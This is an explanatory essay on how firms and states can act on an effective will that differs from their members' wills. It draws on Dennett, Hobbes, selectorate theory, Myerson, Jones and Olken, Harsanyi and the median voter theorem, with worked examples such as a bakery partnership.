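# How firms and states can want something their members do not want

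## What it means for an organisation to want something

Firms, states, armies and committees consist of people with their own aims, but often behave as though they had aims too. A company pursues a larger market share, for example, or a government seeks a warm-water port. Philosophers, economists and political scientists disagree about what it means to say that an organisation has aims, and about how those aims, if they exist, depend on the aims of its members. An organisation's aims cannot simply be copies of its members' aims, because organisations sometimes do what most of their members would rather they did not, and one could conceivably spend years doing what every member hates.

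In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book mostly about how people might control machines smarter than themselves, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses intelligent systems whose parts are themselves agents, such as firms and states. He claims, under the heading "Institution design", that the motivations of such a system depend on both the motivations of its parts and how the parts are organised. A group under a strong dictatorship might act as if its will were the dictator's, while a democratic group might sometimes act more as if its will were a composite or average of its members' wills. He also imagines institutions that would make an organisation act in a way that is "not a simple function" of its members' wills. His example is a totalitarian state that everybody in it hates.

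Bostrom hedges all this heavily. He does not say how an observer could tell that a state acts as if it had a will, or what would count as a simple function. Without answers to both, nobody can check the claim against a real state or firm.

A *composite system* acts as one agent and has parts that are themselves agents. These parts are its *subagents*, or its members if they are people. A car is not a composite system, because no part of a car wants anything. A crowd is a doubtful case, because its parts want things but it hardly acts as one agent. *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue about agents that consist of other agents, contrasts crowds with corporations. We understand a crowd through individual behaviour and the physics of crowds, whereas it is often useful to model a corporation as an agent with goals, strategies and beliefs about its market. The *effective will* of a composite system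 is the set of goals that best explain and predict what it does, whether or not it has a mind.

### How to tell whether an organisation has a will

An observer can read goals into almost anything, so the definition needs a test. *True Believers*, by the philosopher Dennett (1981), describes a method of prediction that he calls the intentional stance. The observer treats the object as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and desire, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever furthers those desires in the light of those beliefs. On Dennett's view, if many such predictions are reliably correct, the object has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

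An organisation has an effective will in the sense that ascribing goals to the whole lets an observer predict its conduct better, or with far less work, than listing its members' acts does. Suppose a central bank aims at two per cent inflation and inflation has risen to four. An observer who has never heard of anybody on its board can predict higher interest rates. The observer could in principle reach the same prediction by tracking which forecasts each member read and how each voted, but this would take an enormous amount of work and would have to start afresh whenever the board changed. The observer could still use the goal to predict the bank's conduct after half the members had left.

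Dennett considers the objection that his account would let us say a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replies that this adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit. Likewise, saying that a ministry "wants" to issue the same form it has issued for forty years only restates its record. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) address a mathematical version of this problem in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so a careless definition would make everything an agent. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour differs in at least some cases where its surroundings work differently.

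A harder worry is that "better prediction" depends on who is predicting. Dennett wrote in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he first defined the idea, that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for explaining and predicting it. A Martian physicist who could track every particle on Wall Street would not need to consider brokers' desires. Dennett later answered that the Martian would still miss a real pattern. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of finger and tongue, and the market responds in the same way to all of them. Observers can choose whether to take up the intentional stance, he says, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. This applies fairly well to firms, since a purchase order has the same effect whichever clerk signs it.

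Dennett's procedure does not test whether the object feels anything. He applies it to chess computers, clams, thermostats and even apple trees, which he describes as cautious about concluding that spring has come. A termite colony is closer to an organisation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that it may be unreasonable to credit a single termite with the goal of building a mound, although that goal predicts the colony's behaviour very well. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) likewise counts organisations and governments as agents because it is useful to describe them in terms of goals. So an effective will does not require consciousness. Whether groups have beliefs and desires in the full sense is a separate dispute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, a common response is to treat all such ascriptions as fictions, while Tollefsen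 (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, argues that certain groups are literally agents with intentions. The two camps can still agree about what a firm will do next, which is enough for examining how its conduct depends on its members.

Conduct seldom singles out one set of goals, and no definition removes this weakness in the test. A firm that sells below cost may want customers or may want its rival bankrupt, and for a while the two hypotheses predict the same prices. Jørgensen and colleagues note that behaviour does not in general identify what an agent is maximising. They are more careful than *Aligned with Whom?*, which treats goals and actions as descriptions that can each be worked out from the other. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of the same person may do about equally well. An organisation's effective will may likewise be indeterminate in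 borderline cases.

How well a group passes the test can also depend on its voting rule, and Jørgensen and colleagues have measured this in a simulation. They modelled five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, each country voting on its own level of pollution *q*. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *Q* is the world total and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. People gain from pollution at home up to a point and are harmed by the world total. The votes settle into an *equilibrium*, in which nobody gains by changing only their own conduct. The researchers then replaced each country's citizens with a single agent whose utility has the same form. They changed the citizens' tastes, as a tax or a campaign might, and a neural network learned to translate those changes into changes in the five agents' tastes. They then checked whether the agents would reach the same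 pollution levels as the 1,000 voters.

The five-agent model's accuracy depended on which of three rules the countries used to make decisions. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others so that they have reason to vote honestly, the model's prediction error was 95.0 per cent lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change. The error was 88.6 per cent lower than the baseline's when each country took the median of its citizens' votes, but 9.3 per cent higher when a citizen drawn by lot decided alone. Although each drawn citizen has a will, the country has none that lasts from one draw to the next.

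The simulation is a proof of concept, as the researchers say, with invented citizens and a formula chosen for convenience. Its baseline also does not compare the country-level description with a member-by-member one. But the simulation does illustrate how a country can have stable goals under one procedure and almost none under another.

### Three readings of "not a simple function"

The other gap in Bostrom's account is the phrase "not a simple function", which can be made exact with two terms from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. A *profile* is the full list of the members' preferences or judgments. An *aggregation rule* turns a profile into one preference, judgment or choice for the group. This setting assumes that the members and the group have views about the same options, which may not hold. *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a mathematical treatment of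 how agents combine into a "superagent", allows the whole to have options that its parts lack, such as signing a treaty, which a state can do but no citizen can. Comparing the will of a state with the wills of its citizens therefore requires asking what the citizens want the state to do.

Any fixed rule that works only on the members' views is a function of the profile, however odd its results. Bostrom's phrase must therefore mean something narrower than "not a function", and it could mean any of these:

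- (a) the same wills, under another procedure, would yield another act;
- (b) nobody can compute the group's stance on a question from the members' stances on that question alone;
- (c) the group acts against what all its members prefer.

A small committee is enough to tell them apart. Three partners, Ada, Ben and Cleo, own a bakery and must decide whether to open a second shop. They agree that they should open it only if demand in the next town is strong and the bank will lend on bearable terms. Later they add a further condition, that they can find a good manager. Their honest opinions are these:

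| | Strong demand? | Bearable loan? | Good manager? | Open, on the first two conditions? | Open, on all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Without the manager, the example follows a pattern that Moen (2019) sets out using only letters in *Redundant Group Agency*. If the partners vote directly on the shop, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on each condition and let the answers decide, demand and the loan each pass by two to one, and the shop opens. The same opinions can therefore produce opposite acts, which is all that reading (a) requires. This requirement is so easy to meet that even a dictatorship meets it, since the bakery opens the shop if Ada is in charge and does not if Ben is.

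Reading (b) needs a little more explanation. Suppose the partners vote on each condition separately, and Cleo loses faith in the loan as well. She and Ben are still against the shop, and Ada is still for it. But the loan now fails by two to one, so the shop that would have opened does not. Predicting the bakery's decision therefore requires knowing the partners' reasons as well as their conclusions about the shop. The result of a plain vote on the shop depends only on their conclusions, so this kind of gap between group and members comes from the procedure.

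Moen, a political theorist, uses the same pattern to attack the idea that groups are agents in their own right. Ben opposes the shop. If stopping it matters more to him than being truthful about demand, he can say demand is weak even though he believes it is strong. The vote on demand then fails by two to one, Ben gets his way, and the partnership officially holds an opinion that two of its three members privately reject. This will puzzle an observer who treats the bakery as a rational agent with good information, but Ben's motives explain it. Moen concludes that the intentional stance is a reliable guide to groups only under ideal circumstances. The objection is strong where members care mainly about outcomes and can guess how the others will vote. Reading (a) still holds as a point about procedures, though the objection suggests that the practical difference between two procedures may shrink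 once people learn to vote strategically. With Ben's lie, the vote on conditions gives the same result as the vote on the shop.

Once the manager is included, each partner believes that exactly one of the three conditions fails, and so opposes opening. Yet every condition has two votes out of three. If the partners vote honestly on each condition, they open a shop that none of them wants. This is a *unanimity failure*: the organisation does one thing although every member prefers another that was available. It could not happen with two conditions. Both would pass only with at least four favourable votes, and three people who each reject at least one condition can cast at most three. Passing three conditions takes six favourable votes, and the partners cast exactly six.

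A unanimity failure can also occur without an unusual rule. Suppose the bakery opens on Sundays, all three partners loathe it, and a simple majority could end it. If each partner expects the other two to vote for Sundays, a single vote against changes nothing, so three votes in favour are an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, because a partner loses nothing by voting against and might help end Sunday opening. But if there is a small penalty for being the only objector, anyone who expects to be alone does worse by voting against. Bostrom's hated state is the same case on a larger scale, since each citizen could be worse off revolting alone than playing their part.

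Reading (c) is the strongest of the three in the sense that matters for politics, because no member supports what the organisation does. When the bakery opened its shop on two conditions, at least Ada was satisfied. But (c) does not logically imply (b). A rule that always prescribed the same act would go against everyone's wishes once everyone disliked that act, yet everyone could easily compute its result.

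### Four views of the organisation's will

Theories of where an organisation's conduct comes from fall roughly into four groups. The simplest view is that an organisation wants what its ruler wants, and the other members matter as instruments or obstacles. A second is that it wants a blend of what its members want, whether an average, a compromise or the wish of the majority. A third is that it wants what its procedures produce from the members' preferences and judgments, which may be something few or none of them want. A fourth is that there is no common will, and the organisation's conduct is an equilibrium among people who are each responding to the others.

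Bostrom's dictatorship matches the view that an organisation wants what its ruler wants, and his democracy matches the view that it wants a blend of what its members want. His remaining case could fit either of the other two views. The bakery shows why those two are worth separating. Its unwanted shop came from a rule that combined honest votes badly, while its unwanted decision about Sundays came from votes that did not express what anyone wished. If an organisation acted against the wishes of every member, including its ruler, it could not be following either the ruler or a blend.

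## First view: an organisation wants what its ruler wants

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave this view its strongest form. He argued that a multitude has no will of its own, because it is many people with many wills. It becomes one person only when one man or one assembly represents them all and acts in their name. He wrote that "the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented" makes it one. The subjects can disagree about everything and the state will still have a single will, because the representative's will counts as everybody's.

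Hobbes derives this from the ordinary relation between an agent and a client. When an agent signs a contract with a client's authority, the contract binds the client. Hobbes calls the agent the actor and the client the author. On his account, people create a state when each agrees with every other to authorise the same actor, the sovereign, without limit, provided the others do so too. Every subject, including those who voted for somebody else, is then the author of whatever the sovereign does, so a rebel whom the sovereign puts to death is the author of his own punishment.

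Hobbes would therefore see no puzzle in a state that all its subjects hate, since each subject would be the author of acts he detests. But authorship in this sense determines who is responsible for an act without explaining what caused it. The sovereign's goals will explain and predict the state's conduct only if the subjects do as he orders. Hobbes thinks they will, because the power they have given the sovereign lets him shape their wills by terror. This adds a factual claim to his doctrine about right, namely that we can predict what a state will do from what its ruler wants.

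The claim is clearest when the sovereign is one man. Hobbes also allows the sovereign to be an assembly, whose majority speaks for the whole. He notes that an assembly with an even number of members often ties, which leaves it "mute", and that one in which every member has a veto is often mute when it matters most, especially in war. An assembly's will therefore depends on its voting rule as well as on its members.

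Hobbes's starting point is also doubtful. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) rejects the idea that without a well-organised state each individual would stand alone against all the others. People everywhere live in local groups, and founding a national state means imposing its leaders' authority on those groups. A new ruler's subjects may therefore already take orders from local leaders, whom he has to win over or break.

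### Two kinds of dictator

In social choice theory, a dictator is a member whose preference the group always shares, whatever the other members want. This is different from being a ruler who commands. Suppose all the members of a dairy cooperative vote on the price of milk, but the rules set the price at whatever the oldest member writes on her ballot. She is a dictator in the sense that matters for Arrow's theorem on voting rules, though she gives no orders and may not even know the rule exists. A general who has seized power may command thousands of soldiers without being a dictator in this sense. If he wants a war but drops the idea when his colonels object, the state's choice has not matched his preference.

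The definition requires the organisation to want what its ruler wants under every possible combination of members' preferences, and no historical record can establish that. Suppose that for twenty years a state has done exactly what its president announced. He may have been able to get anything he wanted, or he may have consulted his generals each time and announced only what they would accept. The public record would look the same in both cases. Whether the state meets the definition depends on what it would do if the president wanted something that the people whose support he needs did not.

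### What a ruler owes the people who keep him in office

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes that dependence with two numbers, *S* and *W*. *S* is the size of the *selectorate*, which is everybody who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. *W* is the size of the *winning coalition*, the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The selectorate is the electorate in a mass democracy, but in an autocracy it may be the officers above a certain rank or the members of the only legal party. The same four political scientists developed the theory at book length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

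The leader has a fixed revenue. She can spend it on public goods, such as the rule of law or national defence, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, which go only to her coalition. She keeps whatever is left. Suppose she has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100 supporters, she can give each only $10, so they will prefer the public good, and she has reason to provide it even if she doesn't care about the public. With 50 supporters, each would get $20, so the two options are worth the same to them.

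Then a rival tries to lure her supporters away. He needs some of them to gain office, but once there he can form his coalition from anyone in the selectorate, and nobody knows beforehand whom he will choose. A defector's chance of a lasting place in his coalition is therefore about *W*/*S*.

A simplified case with only private goods shows why a small ratio makes loyalty cheap. Suppose the revenue is $1,000 a year, the coalition has ten members, and people value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A rival can offer each of the ten at most $100, by spending his whole first year's revenue on them.

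- If the selectorate has 1,000 members, *W*/*S* is 1/100. A defector collects $100 once and then almost certainly gets nothing. The leader can match this by paying each supporter about $10 a year, which leaves her about $899.
- If the selectorate has 20 members, *W*/*S* is 1/2. A defector has an even chance of staying on the payroll, so the leader must pay each supporter about $18 a year. She keeps about $818.

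If the leader needed the whole selectorate, defectors would risk nothing, so she would have to match the rival's $100 and would keep nothing.

A ratio of 1/100 usually goes with a coalition that is small in absolute terms, as in a one-party state with a vast membership and a small inner circle. The theory predicts patronage and corruption there, and a leader who can stay in power while spending little. A ratio of about 1/2 in a large electorate favours public goods, because no leader can bribe millions of people one by one. But the ratio alone does not determine how a leader spends. A junta of 20 officers whose leader needs the support of ten also has a ratio of 1/2, yet she will do better by bribing those ten than by building roads.

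Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate this logic with farm policy in several African countries, an example they take from the political scientist Robert Bates. State marketing boards bought all the crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price. The governments kept production up with cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. A higher price would have helped every farmer, whereas a government could reserve the subsidised fertiliser for its friends. According to the Independent Institute's review of their 2003 book, the general conclusion is that bad policies often help a leader stay in power and good ones often make that harder.

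This is awkward for the view that a state wants what its ruler wants. In the theory, all leaders want office and money, and their characters otherwise hardly matter. A crook and a reformer who depended on the same coalition would hand out much the same fertiliser, even though the reformer might not want to. But in the theory a ruler can also follow her own wishes with the money she does not need to stay in office, spending it on a private fortune or on hospitals. The share she can spend freely is largest where *W*/*S* is smallest, so a ruler's tastes should show most clearly in what autocracies of this type do.

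The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method in the 2003 book suffers from omitted variable bias, so some effects attributed to coalition size may come from other features of democracy. This objection does not affect the argument about defectors, but it weakens the claim that coalition size explains most of democracy's effects.

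### Why a ruler needs people who can remove him

In selectorate theory, supporters doubt the rival's promises. The economist Roger Myerson (2008) asks in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* why they should believe the leader's promises either. A leader fighting for power needs captains who will risk their lives for a later reward. Once he has won, he can rule for a while without them, and he gains nothing by paying them. Captains who foresee this will not fight for him.

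Myerson models the problem on an imaginary island whose ruler collects a steady revenue until a challenger arrives. A leader with *n* captains defeats a rival with *m* captains with probability *nˢ*/(*nˢ* + *mˢ*), where *s* measures how much an advantage in numbers matters. In his example, *s* is 1.5, the revenue is 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. A battle costs each captain 5, and everybody discounts the future at 5 per cent a year.

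When both sides have 30 captains, each side wins half the time. A captain will then fight only for an income of at least 2.5 a year, so the whole force costs 75 and the ruler keeps 15. Allowing for the risk of defeat, an honest ruler's position is worth 100 to him in peacetime. If he cheated all his captains, he would keep the full 90 a year until the next challenger removed him, which is worth 360. Because he would gain more by cheating, no sensible captain would trust his promise to pay.

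The ruler can make his promises credible only if he would lose something by breaking them, and how much he would lose depends on whether the captains talk to each other.

| The ruler's relation to his captains | What happens if he cheats one of them | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | Only that captain deserts him | about 12 captains |
| Weak court | All the captains hear of it and desert him at the next challenge | about 16 captains |
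| Strong court | All the captains hear of it and he falls at once | about 38 captains |

When leaders with strong courts compete for the island, each settles on 30 captains. An absolute ruler or a ruler with a weak court cannot recruit any captains against a rival who has 30. So a leader who faces competition can win power only if his supporters can depose him.

Hobbes had argued for nearly the reverse. His sovereign makes no covenant with his subjects, so he cannot break one, and they may never lawfully depose him. On Myerson's reasoning, such a sovereign would have great trouble finding an army. Similar reasoning applies to public finance. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power*, the English Crown could borrow far more, and more cheaply, once it had limited its own power and lenders trusted it to repay. It then became much better at pursuing its own goals, such as winning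 wars against France. A ruler who gives up some powers may thus get more of what he wants overall.

Even so, the state does not always do what the ruler wants at the time. In Myerson's example, the ruler would prefer to cut his force from 30 captains to about 23 in peacetime, but the court prevents him. The state goes on paying 30 because he wanted 30 on the eve of battle and his captains can hold him to that number.

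The court protects only those whose mistreatment would alarm the courtiers. Myerson notes that a ruler can cheat people whom the court regards as alien without losing the court's trust. He could treat his 30 captains fairly and rob everyone else on the island. A written constitution can also bind him, but only if his supporters would see a breach of it as a sign that he might cheat them next. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions in a dictatorship constrain the leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens people who could challenge him. A parliament of obedient deputies who control no budgets or troops would not constrain him.

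Stalin and Ivan the Terrible are counterexamples, since both terrorised their own courtiers and kept power. Myerson accepts that an established tyrant can create so much suspicion that nobody dares to coordinate against him. He regards such cases as exceptional, because early supporters who had foreseen the terror would never have helped the tyrant to power. He also points out that the Soviet party elite gained secure privileges after Stalin's death. This is a fair answer about how regimes begin, but it offers less reassurance about how long a tyranny can last once its early supporters have made their mistake. During that time, very little may constrain the tyrant.

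### What a ruler cannot find out

A ruler whose orders everyone obeys may still not know what is going on. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) observes that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether his people really worship him or only pretend to. His example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. The Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every available prize, and their delegates applauded his singing after dinner, so he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

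Wintrobe argues that the more people fear a ruler, the less they will say against him, and so the less he knows about what they think. He infers that a dictator has more reason to be afraid the more powerful he becomes. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu, who stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989 to condemn unrest in another city. A crowd had cheered him in the same square in 1968, but the one that party officials hastily gathered in 1989 jeered him. Video shows his shock, and he was dead within four days.

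Gehlbach and colleagues then build a model to check whether Wintrobe's conclusion follows. Neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. Both see only whether the public cheers him, and people may cheer out of fear. He can call out the security forces in advance, which always keeps him in power but involves some loss to him. Without them, he falls if he is unpopular and the opposition challenges him. In the model, repression makes the cheering less informative and reduces the ruler's loss from calling out the security forces.

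Imagine 100 rulers, of whom 40 are popular and always get cheers. Suppose the opposition will challenge an unprotected ruler if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that he is unpopular.

In a mild regime, perhaps only 6 of the 60 unpopular rulers get cheers. Of the 46 rulers who hear cheering, 40 are popular, so the opposition does not challenge them and they need no protection. In a harsher regime, suppose 30 of the unpopular rulers get cheers. Now 30 of the 70 who hear cheering are unpopular, or 43 per cent, and the opposition will challenge them. The ruler must either pay for protection that he probably does not need or gamble that the cheers are sincere. He gambles if protection would cost him more than 43 per cent of the value of his office. In a very harsh regime, perhaps 54 of the 60 get cheers, so a ruler can learn almost nothing from them. But he already pays his police,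 so he calls them out every time and survives.

Wintrobe's conclusion is therefore too general. Fear does destroy the ruler's information, but in this model the danger is greatest at moderate levels of repression, and the harshest ruler is safe, though often for no good reason. This result depends on assuming that the police obey once he calls them out, which itself needs explaining. Gehlbach and colleagues also find that a ruler can ease the dilemma by giving up some control, as with Myerson's court, and holding partly competitive elections. If he wins an election that is honest enough to be informative, the opposition will not challenge him, even though some of the victories come from fraud.

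None of this refutes the view that the state wants what its ruler wants. The Romanian officials did gather a crowd for Ceauşescu. An observer who knew only that he wished to stay in power would not have predicted the rally, but one who also knew that he expected applause might have. Dennett's method predicts behaviour from beliefs as well as desires, and here the relevant beliefs were false. But a ruler gets most of his beliefs from other people. An official who leaves a famine out of his report changes what the state does, just as an order would, and the ruler may never find out.

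### What happens when a ruler dies

Félix Houphouët-Boigny, president of Côte d'Ivoire from 1960 to 1993, said his country had no number two, three or four, only a number one: "that's me and I do not share my decisions." The economists Jones and Olken (2005) quote him at the start of *Do Leaders Matter?*, the best-known attempt to measure how much a national leader matters. They ask whether a country's economic growth changes when its leader does.

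Comparing growth before and after every change of leader would mislead, because the economy affects who stays in office. American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom, and fast growth makes coups rarer. Jones and Olken therefore looked at leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths is close to random with respect to the economy. They excluded assassinations, since an assassin may well be responding to the state of the country. Economists have applied the same idea to the sudden deaths of chief executives.

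Jones and Olken's data cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office, 28 by assassination, 65 of natural causes and 12 in accidents. Enough growth data existed for 57 of the 77 natural and accidental deaths. For each of the 57, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether the changes, in either direction, were larger than the normal variation in a country's growth. They did not test the average change because growth should fall after a good leader dies and rise after a bad one does.

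The changes were larger, with a variance about 31 per cent higher than ordinary fluctuations would produce. If leaders made no difference, a result this strong would turn up about 6 times in 100 on one statistical test and about 2 times in 100 on another, which ranks each change against those in the same country's other years. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. As a check, they moved the supposed dates of death back by five or six years and found nothing unusual. They also found that past growth did not predict the deaths.

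In the sample, the deaths of 29 autocrats led to significant changes in growth, estimated at 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong for the nine who ruled without political parties and absent for the 15 who ruled with them. These groups are small, and a test on 22 deaths could easily miss a modest effect. Still, one would expect this pattern if parties and legislatures limit what a leader can do.

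It also counts against the strictest reading of selectorate theory. A leader's fatal heart attack does not immediately change the size of the winning coalition, so if coalition and selectorate alone determined policy, the next leader should have carried on much as before. Under autocrats, growth often changed, which fits the idea that such leaders have a large share of the state's resources to use as they please. Sometimes, though, the successor also changed the institutions. After Samora Machel of Mozambique died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and multi-party democracy. Average growth rose from −7.7 per cent a year under Machel to 2.4 per cent afterwards, but nobody can separate the effect of the new leader from that of the new institutions.

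Later work has made individual stories of this kind harder to trust. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few individual leaders made a statistically significant contribution to growth. This is consistent with the earlier result, because leaders can differ in general even if growth figures are too noisy to identify the good ones. But a boom or collapse under a particular ruler is not enough reason to credit or blame him. Jones and Olken also weakened a claim from their December 2003 draft, that growth tends to improve substantially after an autocrat dies. By 2005, they reported an average rise of only 0.4 percentage points, which did not differ significantly from the slight fall after democratic leaders died.

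These deaths show how much a ruler influences a state, but he can influence it without the state wanting what he wants. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and by 5.9 per cent afterwards. Even if Mao caused the whole difference, it would not follow that he wanted slow growth. He wanted collective farms and a Cultural Revolution, and his state carried out both. Someone who knew his wishes could have predicted these campaigns much better than their results.

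A state can therefore want what its ruler wants, but only within limits. Those limits are widest when the ruler answers to no party or legislature and has supporters who would lose nearly everything by defecting. Even then, they probably vary by subject. Jones and Olken found clear changes in inflation after autocrats died, mixed evidence of changes in government spending and trade, and no evidence of changes in armed conflict, though wars are rare enough that they might have missed an effect. One plausible reason for the difference is that a ruler can have money printed by ordering a single bank to do it, while a budget or a war needs the cooperation of many people with aims of their own.

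## Second view: an organisation wants a blend of what its members want

Where nobody can get their way alone, a natural guess is that the organisation will want something in between. Bostrom's averaged democratic will is one such guess. But if half a cabinet wants a port and the other half wants lower taxes, somebody has to put both wishes on one scale before they can be averaged. The economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which a group must want something very like an average.

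### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, works with *utilities*, which are numbers that record how much a person wants each outcome. Someone who maximises *expected utility* values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a new shop is worth 10 to Ada when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, a shop with a 60 per cent chance of success is worth 6 to her. His theorem needs three conditions:

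- every member ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the group;
- the members and the group all use the same probabilities;
- if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the members' utilities, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *wₙuₙ*, plus a constant that does not affect any choice.

The proof relies on how the group must value a mixture of two gambles. Each gamble can be described by its value to each member, so (5, 5) is worth 5 to Ada and 5 to Ben. If two gambles have the same description, both members are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's valuation can therefore depend only on the description. Suppose the group values doing nothing, (0, 0), at 0, Ada's favourite plan, (10, 0), at 6 and Ben's, (0, 10), at 4. A coin toss between the two plans is worth (5, 5) to the members. Because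 the group maximises expected utility, it must value the toss at 5, halfway between 6 and 4. It must then value every other (5, 5) plan at 5, including a compromise that involves no chance. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, and only a weighted sum of the members' values is consistent with all of them. Here the weights are 0.6 for Ada and 0.4 for Ben.

These conditions put few limits on the weights. They allow a weight of 1 for the ruler and 0 for everyone else, so a state that wants exactly what its ruler wants is a special case of a blend. They also allow negative weights, and a state that gave all its citizens negative weights would want the reverse of whatever they wanted. To rule that out, we need to add the condition that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. Giving every member a positive weight takes a slightly stronger condition, that the group prefers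 whatever at least one member prefers and no member opposes.

*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* compares the result to an election in which some people's votes count for more than others', as at a shareholders' meeting. Harsanyi favoured equal weights because an impartial judge who might find himself in anybody's place would want the highest average utility, but organisations are seldom impartial judges. There is also no natural unit for comparing one person's utility with another's. If we multiply all Ada's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the group makes the same choices, so an observer who knew only those choices could not tell how much the group cared about Ada.

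### A duel that both men want

Harsanyi's theorem fails if the members disagree about the facts. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each man values winning at 1, dying at −5 and calling off the duel at 0. Each is 85 per cent sure that he will win. Fighting is therefore worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to each, so both want to fight.

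Suppose a group consisting of these two men adds up their utilities using a single probability, *p*, that the first man wins. The duel is worth *p* − 5(1 − *p*) to him and (1 − *p*) − 5*p* to his opponent. The sum is −4 whatever *p* is, because one man will gain 1 and the other will lose 5. A group that maximises this sum will therefore call off the duel, even though its members unanimously want to hold it.

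Gilboa and colleagues call this *spurious unanimity*, a term they take from the economist Philippe Mongin. The men disagree about who should win, and they agree about what to do only because they also disagree about who will win. The same thing can happen in a political party, where two factions may both vote for an early leadership contest because each is sure of winning it. Earlier theorists, including Mongin, had proved that when members differ in both beliefs and tastes, a group without a dictator cannot in general both maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous preference.

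Gilboa and colleagues propose to fix this by respecting unanimity only where everybody agrees on the probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted sum of their beliefs. With equal weights, the duellists' group would put the first man's chances at 50 per cent and call off the duel. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no argument for the duel, not that this proves the duel wrong.

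Agreement on probabilities can mislead too. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people who give an event the same probability may change their minds if they pool their private information. Suppose water lies under the north, middle or south field. One farmer has ruled out the south and the other has ruled out the north, so each thinks there is an even chance that it lies under the middle. Both would accept a contract that pays each of them 10 if the middle is dry and costs each of them 5 if it is not. If they shared what they knew, they would realise that the water must be under the middle field and that the contract would cost them 5 each.

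*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different test, under which a unanimous preference counts only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. The duel fails because each man needs at least a five-in-six chance of winning, and no shared belief can give both men that chance. The farmers' contract passes because a shared belief that the middle is probably dry would justify it for both. The test therefore rules out bets between members but not mistakes they all make together.

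These are all proposals about what a group should do. In practice, when members agree on an act for incompatible reasons, the group will usually do it. An observer who had fitted a weighted sum of the members' preferences to the group's past conduct would then predict a different act from the one every member agreed to.

### Why a vote does not take an average

Organisations decide by voting, hardly ever by adding up utilities, and the result of a vote need not be an average. Suppose five directors want advertising budgets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 million dollars, and each prefers budgets closer to their own ideal. The mean is 6 million, but in a vote between 6 and 3 million, only the director who wants 20 million would choose 6. No other budget can beat 3 million, because the three directors who want 3 million or less prefer it to anything higher, and the three who want 3 million or more prefer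 it to anything lower.

The economist Duncan Black described this pattern in 1948. If the options lie on a line and each member likes options less the further they lie to either side of that member's favourite, the median member's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. If the director who wants 20 million came to want 2,000 million, the mean would rise to 402 million, but the vote would still yield 3 million. The median member is not a dictator, however. If the director who wants 1 million came to want 10 million, the median would move to 4 million, even if the director who wants 3 million objected.

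Voters also have a good reason not to use the mean. If the five stated wishes were averaged, the director who wants 20 million could claim to want 90 million, which would bring the average to 20 million. The others would then greatly understate what they want. The median gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, because a director above it cannot raise it by claiming to want more.

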